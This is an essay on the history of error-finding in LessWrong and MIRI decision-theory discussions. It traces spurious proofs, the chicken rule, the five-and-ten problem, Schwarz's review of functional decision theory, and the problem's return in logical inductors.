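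Slepnev published the problem on 19 May 2011, about thirteen months after Drescher proposed it. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several later posts about it. One of them, orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, gave a model that Slepnev recognized from his own 2011 post. orthonormal had quoted from that post but had not read its second half. According to the later discussion, the problem is troubling for a proof-based agent because its proof system proves that taking one box yields nothing but does not prove that it yields a million, so the agent finds only the misleading result.

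### A proof that needed consistency

In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev said that his agents would stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the two players' payoffs differed slightly. Another commenter thought they would still cooperate and offered this proof:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that the first agent cooperates exactly when the second one does.
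2. There is then a slightly longer proof that an agent that cooperates gets the payoff for joint cooperation, and one that defects gets the payoff for joint defection.
3. Joint cooperation pays more, so both agents cooperate.
4. The statement in line 1 is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so both agents cooperate.

Slepnev found the flaw in line 3. Suppose an agent proves "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2". It will cooperate if its proof system is consistent, but an inconsistent system might also prove "if I defect, I get 42". Löb's theorem applies only if the agents' own system can prove the steps from line 1 to line 3. It cannot, because it cannot rule out the proof of 42 without assuming its own consistency. The commenter marked the argument as wrong and referred readers to Slepnev's explanation.

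Nesov then suggested an agent that cooperates if it can prove that cooperating pays more than defecting. The commenter worked out a version that otherwise defects. This agent cooperates once it finds the right pair of proofs, so nobody has to show that other proofs don't exist. Slepnev thought this would probably work but denied that the agent maximized utility, because a proof that defecting was better would not make it defect. The commenter pointed out that this time he was wrong. In a consistent system, an agent that proves defecting is better will not also prove that cooperating is better, so it will defect by default. For example, it would defect against a program that always cooperates. Slepnev admitted that he had missed this and called the idea "really good".

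The same commenter hoped to extend the idea to other games. Slepnev tested the extension on a bargaining game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars. Each player gets the amount they named if the total is 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The proposed agent would name 5 against a copy of itself. Against a program that always names 9, it would name 1, since a dollar is better than nothing. Anyone expecting to meet this agent would therefore do better to send the program that names 9.

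The commenter conceded the point, then reconsidered how damaging it was, but gave up the idea for another reason. The idea was that each agent would keep a default choice unless it could prove that the alternative was better. The commenter could not show that two such agents would ever reach an outcome in which one kept its default and the other didn't, even if both preferred that outcome.

A comment proposing a design for agents that cannot prove enough about a complicated world contained a simpler mistake. Such an agent would prove statements of the form "if X is true and I take action a, I get u", where X is an unproved assumption, and give more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev noticed that X could be "false", which is very short and lets the agent prove any utility for any action. The commenter added this correction to the comment.

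### Three axioms and a faulty refutation

The newcomer who rewrote Slepnev's set-up as axioms, in the same thread, used A for the action and W for the payoff. Here action 1 is taking both boxes:

1. A = 1 or A = 2.
2. Either A = 1 and W = 1,000, or A = 2 and W = 1,000,000.
3. If "A = a implies W = w" and "A = b implies W = v", and w is greater than v, then A is not b.

These axioms imply A = 2, as the newcomer intended. The refutation with the billion-dollar payoff mistakenly used a payoff of 0 at first. The critic argued that since A = 2, "A = 1 implies W = 0" is true, and that together with "A = 2 implies W = 1,000,000" this gives A = 1. The newcomer saw that it does not, because zero is less than a million and the third axiom therefore rules out A = 1 again. The critic then replaced 0 with 1,000,000,000, and with that change the third axiom ruled out A = 2.

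Convinced, the newcomer tried to repair the axioms. One attempt changed the third axiom to restrict a separate "final" action, but the newcomer immediately suspected that this was conceptually wrong. Another attempt used axioms about all possible agents. Any agent that takes one box gets a million, and any agent that takes both gets a thousand. The agent making the decision finds the possible agent that does best and makes the same choice. This seems to avoid the contradiction as long as some possible agents take one box and others take both, because the statement about each choice then describes real cases. But it tells the agent in advance how payoffs depend on choices, and working that out is most of what the agent has to do. The critic had already made the same objection to the second axiom.

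### Coherent probabilities that mislead

By 6 April 2013, Drescher had also found a difficulty for agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. He was commenting on a new proposal, apparently the framework by Christiano and others, that required the probabilities to be coherent, meaning consistent with the laws of logic and probability. He called the proposal "great work" but asked whether coherence was enough for a UDT agent.

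He defined a statement G that is true exactly when the agent gives G a probability below 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays 5. As far as he could tell, a coherent agent could believe all of the following:

- G has a probability of 0.1.
- The agent is almost certain to take B.
- If it takes A, G is more likely than not to be true.

Given the last belief, the agent values A at less than 5, so it takes B. If it used its overall probability of 0.1 for G, it would value A at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since the agent almost certainly will not take A, coherence barely restricts what it expects to happen if it does.

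Drescher later added that his example met the framework's other two conditions, which concern the agent's axioms and its beliefs about its own probabilities. He noted that nobody had claimed the three conditions were enough. In a reply preserved among Drescher's comments, someone reported "similar 5-and-10-ish problems" and explained why a stronger condition was hard to find. If the agent's beliefs about the case where it takes A had to meet the same conditions, A would still not be the best choice in that case. Since the agent takes only the best choice, it could not consistently imagine taking A.

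### Delays and claims that nobody corrected

Fallenstein seems to have warned about true but misleading statements in the discussion of Slepnev's August 2010 post. His construction appeared about nineteen months later, on 25 March 2012. But he answered the question of a working example within twelve days of orthonormal and Nesov raising it that March. The delay may therefore have been due more to a lack of attention than to the difficulty of the proof, though people may also have worked on it privately.

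The commenter who gave the warning also doubted that anyone could build a reasonably simple world in which a proof-searching agent would intuitively fail. Drescher's problem from April 2010 is arguably such a world. Members of the workshop list knew of it before the comment appeared, but it didn't appear on the public forum until May 2011. The person who replied to the comment also missed the gap in the 99% example.

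A reader noticed a gap in Nesov's September 2010 post, *Controlling Constant Programs*. Nesov wrote that an agent with proofs of two different payoffs for the same action could prove that the action implies a contradiction, which "normally can't happen". The reader asked why not, since deriving a contradiction from a statement is a standard way to disprove it. According to the reply, this would indeed break the algorithm, but the chicken rule would prevent it. The post still has the original sentence and does not mention the rule.

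Nor did anyone correct *Decision Theories*, which still credits gRR with a proof despite the false step in gRR's argument.

The table below lists the documented corrections. Most of the comments show neither a date nor a name, so the delay is often unknown.

| Date | Claim | Who found the flaw | Public or private | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | An agent can use everything it knows when it evaluates a choice | Drescher | Public | About a day after the TDT post | Yudkowsky answered with graph surgery |
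| August 2009 | Drescher's metacircular theory works as stated | Yudkowsky | Public | About a day | Drescher conceded |
| August 2009 | A TDT agent has no reason to change its rule | Unnamed commenter | Public | Unknown | Yudkowsky said the case fell outside TDT's class of problems |
| February 2010 | TDT's test finds what depends on a choice | Drescher | Public | Unknown | Yudkowsky offered a partial repair |
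| April 2010 | UDT succeeds in Newcomb's problem, even with a weak Predictor | Drescher, using examples by Wei Dai and others | Private, then public in May 2011 | About eight months after the UDT post | Unsolved in the threads |
| August 2010 or later | Agents cooperate despite unequal payoffs | Slepnev | Public | Unknown | Author withdrew the proof |
| August 2010 or later | Nesov's cooperating agent ignores reasons to defect | Author of the withdrawn proof | Public | Unknown | Slepnev conceded |
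| August 2010 or later | The cooperating agent extends to other games | Slepnev and the proposal's author | Public | Unknown | Author gave it up |
| August 2010 or later | An agent can add short unproved assumptions | Slepnev | Public | Unknown | Author added the correction |
| August 2010 or later | Three axioms describe a utility maximizer | Unnamed commenter | Public | Unknown | Newcomer tried other axioms |
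| August 2010 or later | A payoff of 0 refutes the axioms | The newcomer | Public | Unknown | Critic repaired the refutation |
| September 2010 or later | An action "normally" cannot imply a contradiction | Unnamed commenter | Public | Unknown | Reply added the chicken rule |
| December 2011 or later | A false proof makes the system "inconsistent" | Misha | Public | Unknown | Slepnev changed it to "unsound" |
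| March 2012 | Nobody could plant a spurious proof | Slepnev | Private, then public | At most twelve days | Nesov conceded |
| March 2012 or later | L + 1 is long enough for the guarded search | Nesov | Public | Unknown | Nesov showed why it was too short |
| March 2012 or later | gRR's world programs fool an ordinary search | Slepnev and gRR | Public | Unknown | Nobody repaired the last attempt |
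| By April 2013 | Coherence might be enough for a UDT agent | Drescher | Public | Unknown | Reply reported similar problems |

This list includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and discussed, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of errors the group caught. It also cannot show whether members found errors faster in public or in private, because only two of the corrections came through the workshop list and most of the messages there never appeared on the forum.

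## Why the error-finding worked

Slepnev emailed his 2010 proof-searching agent to the workshop list before he posted it on LessWrong, and several later results also circulated privately first. We can't explain why the group found so many mistakes without knowing how much of the work happened in the public comments.

### The private list

The chicken rule is older than the post that made it public, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. In a comment on that post, someone who is evidently Nesov wrote that he had worked out the explicit rule "sometime in April", which must mean April 2011, about eight months earlier. He phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Members of the list had been discussing agents without an oracle, and under what conditions such an agent will find the proofs its designer wants. A few days before the December post,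 Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

Members of the list had also already discussed the three repairs that readers of the post suggested, which relied on proof length, on the code of the world alone, and on random actions. Slepnev congratulated the reader who suggested the first two on reaching them so quickly. The members' advantage came from having had these ideas earlier, not from special insight. They already knew some objections to the ideas, which other readers could not look up.

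| Idea | Earlier private version | Public version | What public comments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent must ignore some of what it knows about itself | None known | August 2009 | The idea itself, from Drescher |
| Agent simulates predictor | April 2010 | May 2011 | Mainly doubts about the problem's assumptions |
| Slepnev's proof-searching agent | An email, by August 2010 | August 2010 | The warning about true but misleading statements |
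| Chicken rule | April 2011, by Nesov's account | December 2011 | The correction from "inconsistent" to "unsound" |
| A working spurious proof | March 2012 | 25 March 2012 | The request for an example |

"Comment-driven" therefore fairly describes how people raised objections. Most of the corrections on record happened in public, and the original 2009 objection was a comment. The same was true of other topics on the site. In *Original Research on Less Wrong*, a commenter cites Wei Dai's analysis of the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver must choose at an exit without remembering whether they have already passed one, and adds that the comments resolved it. But the term does not fit how the group built its agents and repairs, because a few people often did that work by email and may have caught many mistakes there before anyone else saw them.

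The decision theory list also had drawbacks. In *What we're losing*, PhilGoetz complained that LessWrong was drifting from specific questions towards general advice about being rational. One reader replied that the list had diluted attention, and possibly curiosity, on the main site. Another, identified in a reply as jimrandomh, had not known that the list existed and wanted to read its archives. jimrandomh was one of the two people who had asked Slepnev to expand his 2010 comment, and the resulting post mentions the list in its first sentence. Somebody replied with the list's address but was not sure who could approve new members. A subscriber who had seen no recent messages learned that nobody had written for about a month.

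When Slepnev published Drescher's problem in May 2011, he asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights such problems needed, or whether members should keep working as "a small clique". One reader favoured the public forum, arguing that the average standard would fall but there would be more good contributions in total, and voting would make them easy to find. The history of the spurious proof gives this view some support, since a public argument between orthonormal and Nesov prompted Slepnev to look for an example. Once he started, the private list seems to have delayed publication by a few days at most.

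### Credit and priority

Participants were careful about credit, and Slepnev was almost anxious about it. After tracing his 2010 agent back through Nesov and Wei Dai to Yudkowsky, he wrote that he really hoped not to offend anyone. In the comments on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Nesov seems, from the context, to have raised the case of a world program that contains no copy of the agent's code. Slepnev replied that he had left this idea out on purpose and would much prefer Nesov and Wei Dai to write about it. "In matters of ethics and priority, one cannot be too careful," he added. Nesov said he would write it up, and *Controlling Constant Programs* appeared on 5 September 2010, about three weeks after Slepnev's post.

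Slepnev had the same worry in December 2011, when he thanked Nesov for setting out the history of the chicken rule and said he was always afraid of seeming to grab priority. A reader thought the result deserved publication in a mainstream journal. Slepnev apparently replied that Nesov had suggested in an email of 4 January that they could now write the work up, and that Wei Dai and Drescher should be co-authors too. Another commenter, evidently Nesov, answered that he first wanted to work out games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for agents with an oracle. Slepnev's comments suggested that the write-up need not wait until every such question was clear.

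It is hard to say whether this care helped anyone find errors. People who caught mistakes got credit by name, which may have encouraged others to look. The custom probably also made it easier to share half-finished ideas, because nobody seems to have feared losing credit for them. But it could slow publication, since Slepnev left topics to people who took longer to write about them. Nesov said in December 2011 that he was reworking a failed draft from August and hoped to finish in about a week. He later edited the comment to say he had posted the finished version "2.5 months late".

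### Arguments in numbered steps

The group wrote many of its claims as programs of a few lines, with proofs about what those programs would do, so a reader could reject one line without disputing the whole theory. The comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* show this most clearly, because one discussion there contained both precise and loose arguments.

A reader asked what would happen if the agent from the post, A, played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program B that cooperates only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev took this to mean that B cooperates exactly when the proof system S proves "A() = B()". He then gave an argument in eight numbered lines that A would stop with an error and B would defect. It began as follows:

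1. S cannot prove any statement of the form "S cannot prove X", because that would amount to proving its own consistency.
2. So S cannot prove that it has no proof of "A does not cooperate".
3. So S cannot prove that A will not act on the chicken rule.
4. So S cannot prove that A and B make the same move.

Slepnev warned that he had not checked the argument carefully and asked people to recheck it. A reader, whom he later named as Douglas, replied that the step from line 3 to line 4 was far too general. If the step were valid, it would apply to any agent of this type, and S could not even prove that A makes the same move as an exact copy of itself. But S obviously can prove "A() = A()". Douglas found another gap between lines 5 and 6. Slepnev accepted both points, said he would work on the argument the next day, and added a note to his comment that it contained a fatal mistake.

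He came back with a short proof about the first action an agent checks, and claimed that it extended to the second. Another reader tried to write out the extension and could prove only something weaker. Slepnev agreed that the reader had found "a real hole" and asked how a corrected version would go. The reader wrote an eight-line version for agents with just two actions, and Slepnev accepted it.

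Douglas also compared several possible versions of B in a reply written in ordinary prose, and concluded that some probably cooperate with A. Slepnev thought the conclusions might be right but the proofs were vague. "Can you debug your reasoning like you debugged mine above?" he asked. Nobody answered. All three exchanges grew out of the same problem in one thread, and Slepnev took part in each, but only the arguments written as separate steps led to a settled result. This is the closest these threads come to a controlled comparison, though it covers a single discussion and the vague argument may have dealt with a harder question.

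The unspecified parts of TDT and UDT also support this explanation. Nobody could refute Wei Dai's "mathematical intuition" component or the step in which TDT draws its causal graph, because neither proposal said how these worked. In 2010 someone, apparently Slepnev, wrote that he had thought about Wei Dai's explanation of the component and no longer believed it could work. He said that proving it worked would require assuming it behaved far better than human mathematical intuition does. He was objecting to the whole approach, and the discussion could go further only if someone built something more definite.

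The error-finding depended on explicit premises, not on programs. Drescher's objection of August 2009 was in ordinary English, and its four steps are as easy to check as anything Slepnev wrote. A formal argument did not guarantee a correction either, since the false step in gRR's proof is fully formal and *Decision Theories* still credits the result.

### Who could check the arguments

Checking these arguments took some knowledge of mathematical logic. One reader who had trouble with Slepnev's posts asked what an agent was, formally, and what it meant for an agent to prove a theorem. A long reply, apparently from Slepnev, explained how to represent programs and proofs as numbers and how a program can refer to its own code. He added that he was "only marginally less confused" than the reader about the field. The reader did not fully understand the answer but came away with a list of things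 to study.

Another exchange broke down because the two sides did not share a formal language. After a long argument, the commenter who thought the 2011 proof refuted itself said the confusion had come from using "common sense" both as the agent's system S and as the system for analysing the agent from outside. The other person could not tell what kind of inference system "common sense" was or how to program it into an agent, and thought further discussion would be unfruitful without more detail.

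Even people who knew the logic could struggle with the notation. One person found the eight-line proof about the second action hard to read because he grouped the symbols differently. The most technical corrections therefore seem to have required a common language, but the checkers did not necessarily have to belong to a small group. Misha and Douglas corrected Slepnev in public. So did the reader who noticed that the agent in the oracle post might be unable to compare real-valued utilities, six weeks after the post appeared. Their comments do not show whether any of them belonged to the list.

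Slepnev's use of MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer research questions, helps separate the two explanations. In the discussion of *What we’re losing*, a commenter, probably Slepnev, reported that he had posted two problems there and received a solution to each within an hour. He recommended the site for any problem that reduces to a short mathematical question in standard terms. Strangers with no interest in decision theory could apparently do part of the work once someone had stated the problem properly.

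Two questions chosen by one person are weak evidence, and answering a well-posed question is different from noticing a flaw in somebody's theory. Still, another commenter wanted to publicize the group's open problems as widely as possible. The person who replied said the bottleneck was formalizing the problems, which he found slow and difficult, and that people at the Singularity Institute were not much faster. If he was right, the scarce skill was turning a vague worry into a question that others could check. The small group did more of this than of the checking.

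Few people wanted to do that kind of work. In the same discussion, Wei Dai said that hardly anyone on LessWrong seemed to be working on the theory of rationality, and wondered how to instil a "burning need to know" in others. He had started with what looked like a fun little puzzle in a well-developed area. Another reader found lists of unsolved problems uninspiring, but could spend fifteen hours on a strange concrete case. Newcomb's problem and similar problems were cases of that kind, and they drew in people who enjoyed precise puzzles. One therefore cannot tell how much of the group's success came from its methods and how much from the kind of people who stayed.

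### Asking for criticism

Slepnev said that he wanted people to read his mathematics uncharitably and "poke holes in it", since otherwise he would not post it. He also corrected his mistakes openly, most visibly by striking out the word "inconsistent". Others did the same. Wei Dai titled his February 2010 post "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the new version of UDT compared whole mappings from observations to actions instead of single actions. In the oracle thread, a commenter said that the chicken rule seemed to solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals. He then replied to himself that the idea was less interesting than he had suspected, because one could get much the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S could not understand. That required finding every copy of the agent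 in the world, which was the original problem.

These habits made corrections quicker and less embarrassing, but they also damaged the record. Under the 2010 post, a commenter deleted a reply after realizing that he had misread the comment above it. Someone else substantially rewrote a judgement about another writer's work, and Wei Dai, judging by the context, suggested that people who did this should also reply to themselves. Readers who followed the site by scanning new comments would otherwise miss the change. Nobody can count the wrong claims that authors silently removed. The surviving threads may make the group look better than it was, because some blunders have vanished, or worse, because some successful corrections vanished with them.

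Criticism could discourage people from posting. In the discussion of *What we're losing*, a commenter passed on an observation from a LessWrong meetup in Paris that comments were usually better than ordinary posts, and ordinary posts better than those in the most prominent section. He guessed that writers expected many clever people to attack anything prominent, so they put only safe restatements there. Another commenter complained of spending many hours on posts that almost everybody then "nit-picked to death". If this is right, it helps explain why so much of the decision theory appeared first in comments and emails, where people could put forward an unfinished argument without claiming much for it.

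An author's willingness to hear criticism is hard to separate from the kind of claim he was making. Slepnev could ask for errors in a proof and then settle the matter by checking one line. Yudkowsky also answered objections at length in 2009, but he often could only argue that a case fell outside the class of problems TDT was meant for.

### Speed and spare time

Fast replies helped in August 2009, when Yudkowsky answered Drescher within about a day, and again in the exchange between Slepnev and Douglas. But they were not the norm. One commenter proposed replacing the chicken rule with a version of Wei Dai's substitution, said that similar comments under other posts had received no response, and asked whether the idea contained some ridiculous mistake. This time another commenter explained that the idea was flawed because the agent would replace calls to itself but not to its twin in a Prisoner's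 Dilemma. In the discussion of *What we're losing*, a commenter asked another, apparently Nesov, why he had never returned to a technical argument as promised. He answered that he found it emotionally difficult to end such a discussion, so he tended to promise to continue and then lose the motivation.

The threads stayed online, which seems to have mattered more than speed. A reader could find a mistake weeks or years later and attach the correction to the original claim. Each article also had a list of later posts under it, which led people to follow-up work. An email exchange among a few members offered less of this, especially to people who did not know it had archives.

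Slepnev best fits the idea that participants had little to lose, because a public mistake in logic would not have threatened his income. He became a research associate of the Singularity Institute on 1 December 2011, but told readers of the oracle post that he was not a paid researcher and did not want to become one as long as he could support himself by programming. He worked at Google and could do decision theory only outside company time.

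Yet he did feel he had something to lose, because he did not want to discredit the institute by making "stupid math mistakes in public". In the postscript to the same post, he said he was still a fan of working in the open and the institute had not sworn him to secrecy, but he might be a little more careful from then on. In another discussion, one participant thought the community was too weak to close itself off at that stage but should probably turn to secrecy later.

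Pay does not distinguish the people who accepted corrections from those who did not. Yudkowsky had a salary from the institute and joined the same arguments, while gRR, whose last proof nobody repaired, used a pseudonym and had no obvious career at stake. The lack of academic rewards more plausibly affected the choice of problem. In the discussion of *What we're losing*, someone who is probably Nesov observed that universities reward people for building on existing knowledge in known ways, even when most of the results are useless. He said progress in decision theory was slow because the field lacked the tools that would suggest manageable problems for "metaphorical grad students". He kept working on it while expecting to produce nothing particularly useful.

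### A journal referee reads the successor theory

The commenters can be compared with a conventional reviewer of functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed from TDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, reviewed a paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and described his report publicly in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended that the journal let the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had found so little support among philosophers.

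An agent following FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended each of its options. If FDT recommends taking one box, then to consider taking both, the agent must imagine a mathematical function returning an output that it does not return. Schwarz objected that nobody has a good model of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, any claim would follow from supposing that FDT recommended both boxes, including that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

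The LessWrong commenters had been working on essentially this difficulty since 2009. Schwarz reached it from the philosophy of conditionals, without an agent that searches for proofs. He mentioned the difference between mathematical truth and provability only to say that it would not help. In 2010 a commenter, apparently Slepnev, had called that difference "the heart of decision theory", and the group's repairs depend on it, because the agent is safe if its own proof search cannot establish which action it will take. But Schwarz's remark is fair for FDT, which does not specify a proof search. Peano arithmetic can also prove what an ordinary program returns, if the program stops, by tracing it step by step, so the difference helps only an agent whose search has limits or whose code calls an oracle.

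His other objections have no close counterpart in the threads. One is that the paper moved between asking what would happen if an agent did something and asking what would happen if FDT recommended it. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the player sees that the large one is empty. If the player took only that box, they would get nothing, at least on the natural reading of the sentence. If FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz thought that Yudkowsky and Soares often treated the answer to the second question as if it answered the first. Their blackmail example shows why it doesn't. FDT recommends refusing to pay because an agent that refuses is less likely to be blackmailed, so the benefit comes from situations in which there is no blackmail to refuse.

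He also asked whether an agent that imagines FDT giving a different output for one decision problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed, which the paper did not say. If the others can change too, FDT might recommend an action because of the advantages of a different action in a different problem. In a related case called Procreation, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist. They prefer a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children, and they end up worse off than a causal decision theorist who declines.

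Some of the remaining complaints required a knowledge of the literature:

- Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the maximizing of expected utility from simpler rules about preferences, adapts easily to FDT. Schwarz thought that FDT violates the theorem's first conditions.
- They assumed that an evidential theorist cannot evaluate an action with probability zero. Schwarz pointed out that many writers, going back to Kolmogorov, have disputed this. People on LessWrong had relied on the same assumption when they worried about dividing by zero.
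- They did not mention David Gauthier or Justin Fisher, who had made similar proposals for similar reasons.
- They said that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. Schwarz replied that the definition of fairness suited FDT, and that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair because the player has no control over what is already in the box.

The commenters had touched on the last of these. Slepnev admitted that he had no strong argument for his definition of a fair problem, and Yudkowsky had used a similar restriction to set aside the counterexample about submitting a different program. But nobody in these discussions pursued the objection that the restriction decided the matter in advance. Most of the active participants already agreed that an agent should take one box. In the thread on Drescher's 2010 problem, Slepnev argued that examining assumptions is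 unproductive and that people should explore their implications instead. He said he had been slow to understand Newcomb's problem because he insisted on denying its premises. That attitude suited a group looking for mistakes inside a theory, but it left outsiders such as Schwarz, who thinks that taking both boxes is rational, to question the starting point.

The comparison is limited because Schwarz was one referee reading a finished philosophical paper, while the commenters were mostly reading short programs and arguments still in progress. To compare how well each kind of reader finds errors, somebody would have to give both the same manuscript with a known number of mistakes.

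Schwarz also said that disagreement was no reason to reject a paper. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers," he wrote. His complaints were about clarity, earlier work and the support for the main claims, and he thought a few more rounds of major revision could have made the paper publishable. He posted the report on his blog, where readers could argue with it, which authors normally cannot do. One objected that most of his examples against FDT were logically impossible, because a perfect predictor would never blackmail an agent that refuses to pay. Schwarz answered that he had meant extremely reliable predictors that are sometimes wrong, and added a clarification.

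## Whether later alignment forums repeated it

LessWrong members still publish proofs about agents, and readers still find mistakes in them. In October 2025 two readers refuted a theorem that its authors had built a larger result on, and the authors accepted the refutation within days. But other members have proposed fixes for the five-and-ten problem without knowing that the original group had found them by 2012.

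### Two forums with restricted membership

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein opened an as-yet unnamed forum for MIRI. She explained in *Welcome!* (2014) that anybody could read it, but only invited people could post or comment. LessWrong had carried discussions of this kind, though they had never been entirely on topic there. MIRI also had results it had not written up because each needed too much background to work well as a stand-alone report. Writing them up would be easier for readers who already knew the background. Fallenstein thanked Slepnev for the initial impetus.

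The forum opened to more contributors on 18 March 2015, when MIRI announced it in *Introducing the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of its early users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory, evidently the workshop list, or had written about the subject on LessWrong. The new forum therefore made some private discussion public, but a stranger who spotted a mistake could no longer simply reply, though newcomers could submit links to work they had published elsewhere. General mathematical logic, machine learning and non-technical philosophy were off topic unless they were directly relevant to MIRI's research.

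The LessWrong team replaced this site with the Alignment Forum. Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum", and that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. The full launch followed on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Those comments reach the Alignment Forum only if one of its members promotes them. The team also imported the posts from MIRI's forum and redirected the old links.

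The AI Alignment Forum still has strict rules on who can post without review. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 Q&A page on the forum still online in 2026, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post and comment without review. Contributions from non-members wait up to three days for review and appear on LessWrong whatever the decision, according to the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an administrator wrote that the forum accepts almost no applicants and prefers to send out invitations. One researcher in the same discussion had applied twice in 2020 without getting an answer. When a co-author published their joint work on the forum, the researcher could not reply to comments on it.

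LessWrong also bars first-time writers from submitting text written by language models, and since 2026 it has required established users to put such text in marked blocks. The 2026 rules exempt code and material that a writer developed with a model's help but describes in their own words, so a newcomer can still report an error that a model found.

### The problem returns with probabilities

While MIRI's forum was still running, Scott Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that the five-and-ten problem also affects agents that use probabilities. He used a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that bet well grow richer and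 have more influence on the prices.

Garrabrant's agent faces the same choice every round. It asks the inductor what payoff to expect if it takes the 5 and if it takes the 10, then takes whichever looks better. One would hope that it learns to take the 10. But suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market, and places two conditional bets:

- If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5.
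- If the agent takes the 10, it gets less than 5, say nothing.

A conditional bet is void if its condition does not come true. The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent expects to get 5 if it takes the 5 and nothing if it takes the 10, and it takes the 5. The bet about the 5 was accurate and the bet about the 10 is void, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. Because the agent never takes the 10, it doesn't find out that the bet about the 10 was bad.

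This closely resembles the example from the 2010 thread, apparently Fallenstein's, in which a probability function leads an agent to avoid the action that would show the function to be wrong. Garrabrant did not refer to that comment, but he connected his result to spurious counterfactuals in proof-based agents.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by taking each action at random with a small probability ε. The bet about the 10 is then sometimes settled, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. Garrabrant saw two drawbacks. A random action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. It can also have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, because nobody could have predicted the random one.

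Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus a bonus of 100 times the probability that the inductor assigned to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets about 105, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets about 10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so in an exploratory round the bonus is the same whichever amount the agent takes, and taking the 10 always yields 5 more. The agent learns from those rounds to take the 10 and loses the bonus. Slepnev had made essentially this objection to random mistakes in 2012.

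Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that an agent knows and a predictor does not. Let a bit b be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees b and takes 5 or 10. When b is 1, it also gets a large reward, say 100, if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b is 0. The best plan is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1, for an average of (5 + 110) / 2 = 57.5. But once the agent sees that b is 0, it can no longer get the reward, and the 10 looks better. An agent that always acts on what it knows gets 10 either way. Similarly, a person with nothing to hide might refuse to answer questions so that refusing won't give anything away when they do have a secret.

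Updateless decision theory was meant for such cases, since an agent using it chooses its whole plan before looking at b. To do this, the agent needs the beliefs it had before it learned b, and a logical inductor has no suitable earlier beliefs. Garrabrant did not know how to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction.

### What the 2017 comments added

A commenter who had worked on the provability-logic version of UDT pointed out that it needs no chicken rule, and suggested that the five-and-ten difficulty might come from approximating an ideal agent rather than from the ideal itself. In another reply, a commenter agreed that proofs could handle Garrabrant's example, because an inductor that follows basic logic and gives probability 1 to anything already proved will predict that taking the 10 yields 10. But the commenter added that people want logical inductors for problems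 where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to, which rules out this remedy.

A third participant proposed giving extra money to traders who bet that each action might happen, so that the market would never treat taking the 10 as nearly impossible. They hoped the rich trader would then lose its wealth without the agent having to explore. The reply pointed out that the rich trader's bet about the 10 is void unless the agent takes the 10, so the trader loses nothing on it, however likely the market thinks that action is.

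This exchange went much like the earlier ones. The proposal was specific, and a single fact about conditional bets refuted it. LessWrong lists dozens of later posts and comments that link to the thread, the latest from January 2026. They include "Density Zero Exploration", from August 2017, and "A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration", published seven months later.

### Repairs that people found again

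LessWrong discussions of the original problem show less continuity. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* criticizes the chicken rule, but a search of the site had turned up no good explanation of the rule to recommend. The post's argument, which is flawed, uses an agent that pictures its choice in advance. Brain scans prove that the agent will picture 5. If it took the 10, it would also have pictured 10, which is a contradiction, so it can prove any payoff it likes for taking the 10. The post argues that the chicken rule would not help because the agent has proved something about its mental images, not about its choice.

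But the same two facts also prove that the agent will not take the 10, and under the chicken rule, an agent that finds such a proof takes the 10. So an agent in a sound system cannot have both facts unless it stops searching before it combines them. Nobody in the thread pointed this out. The one reader who discussed the example asked how it was a game of chicken, then suggested that picturing the number was just a mental quirk.

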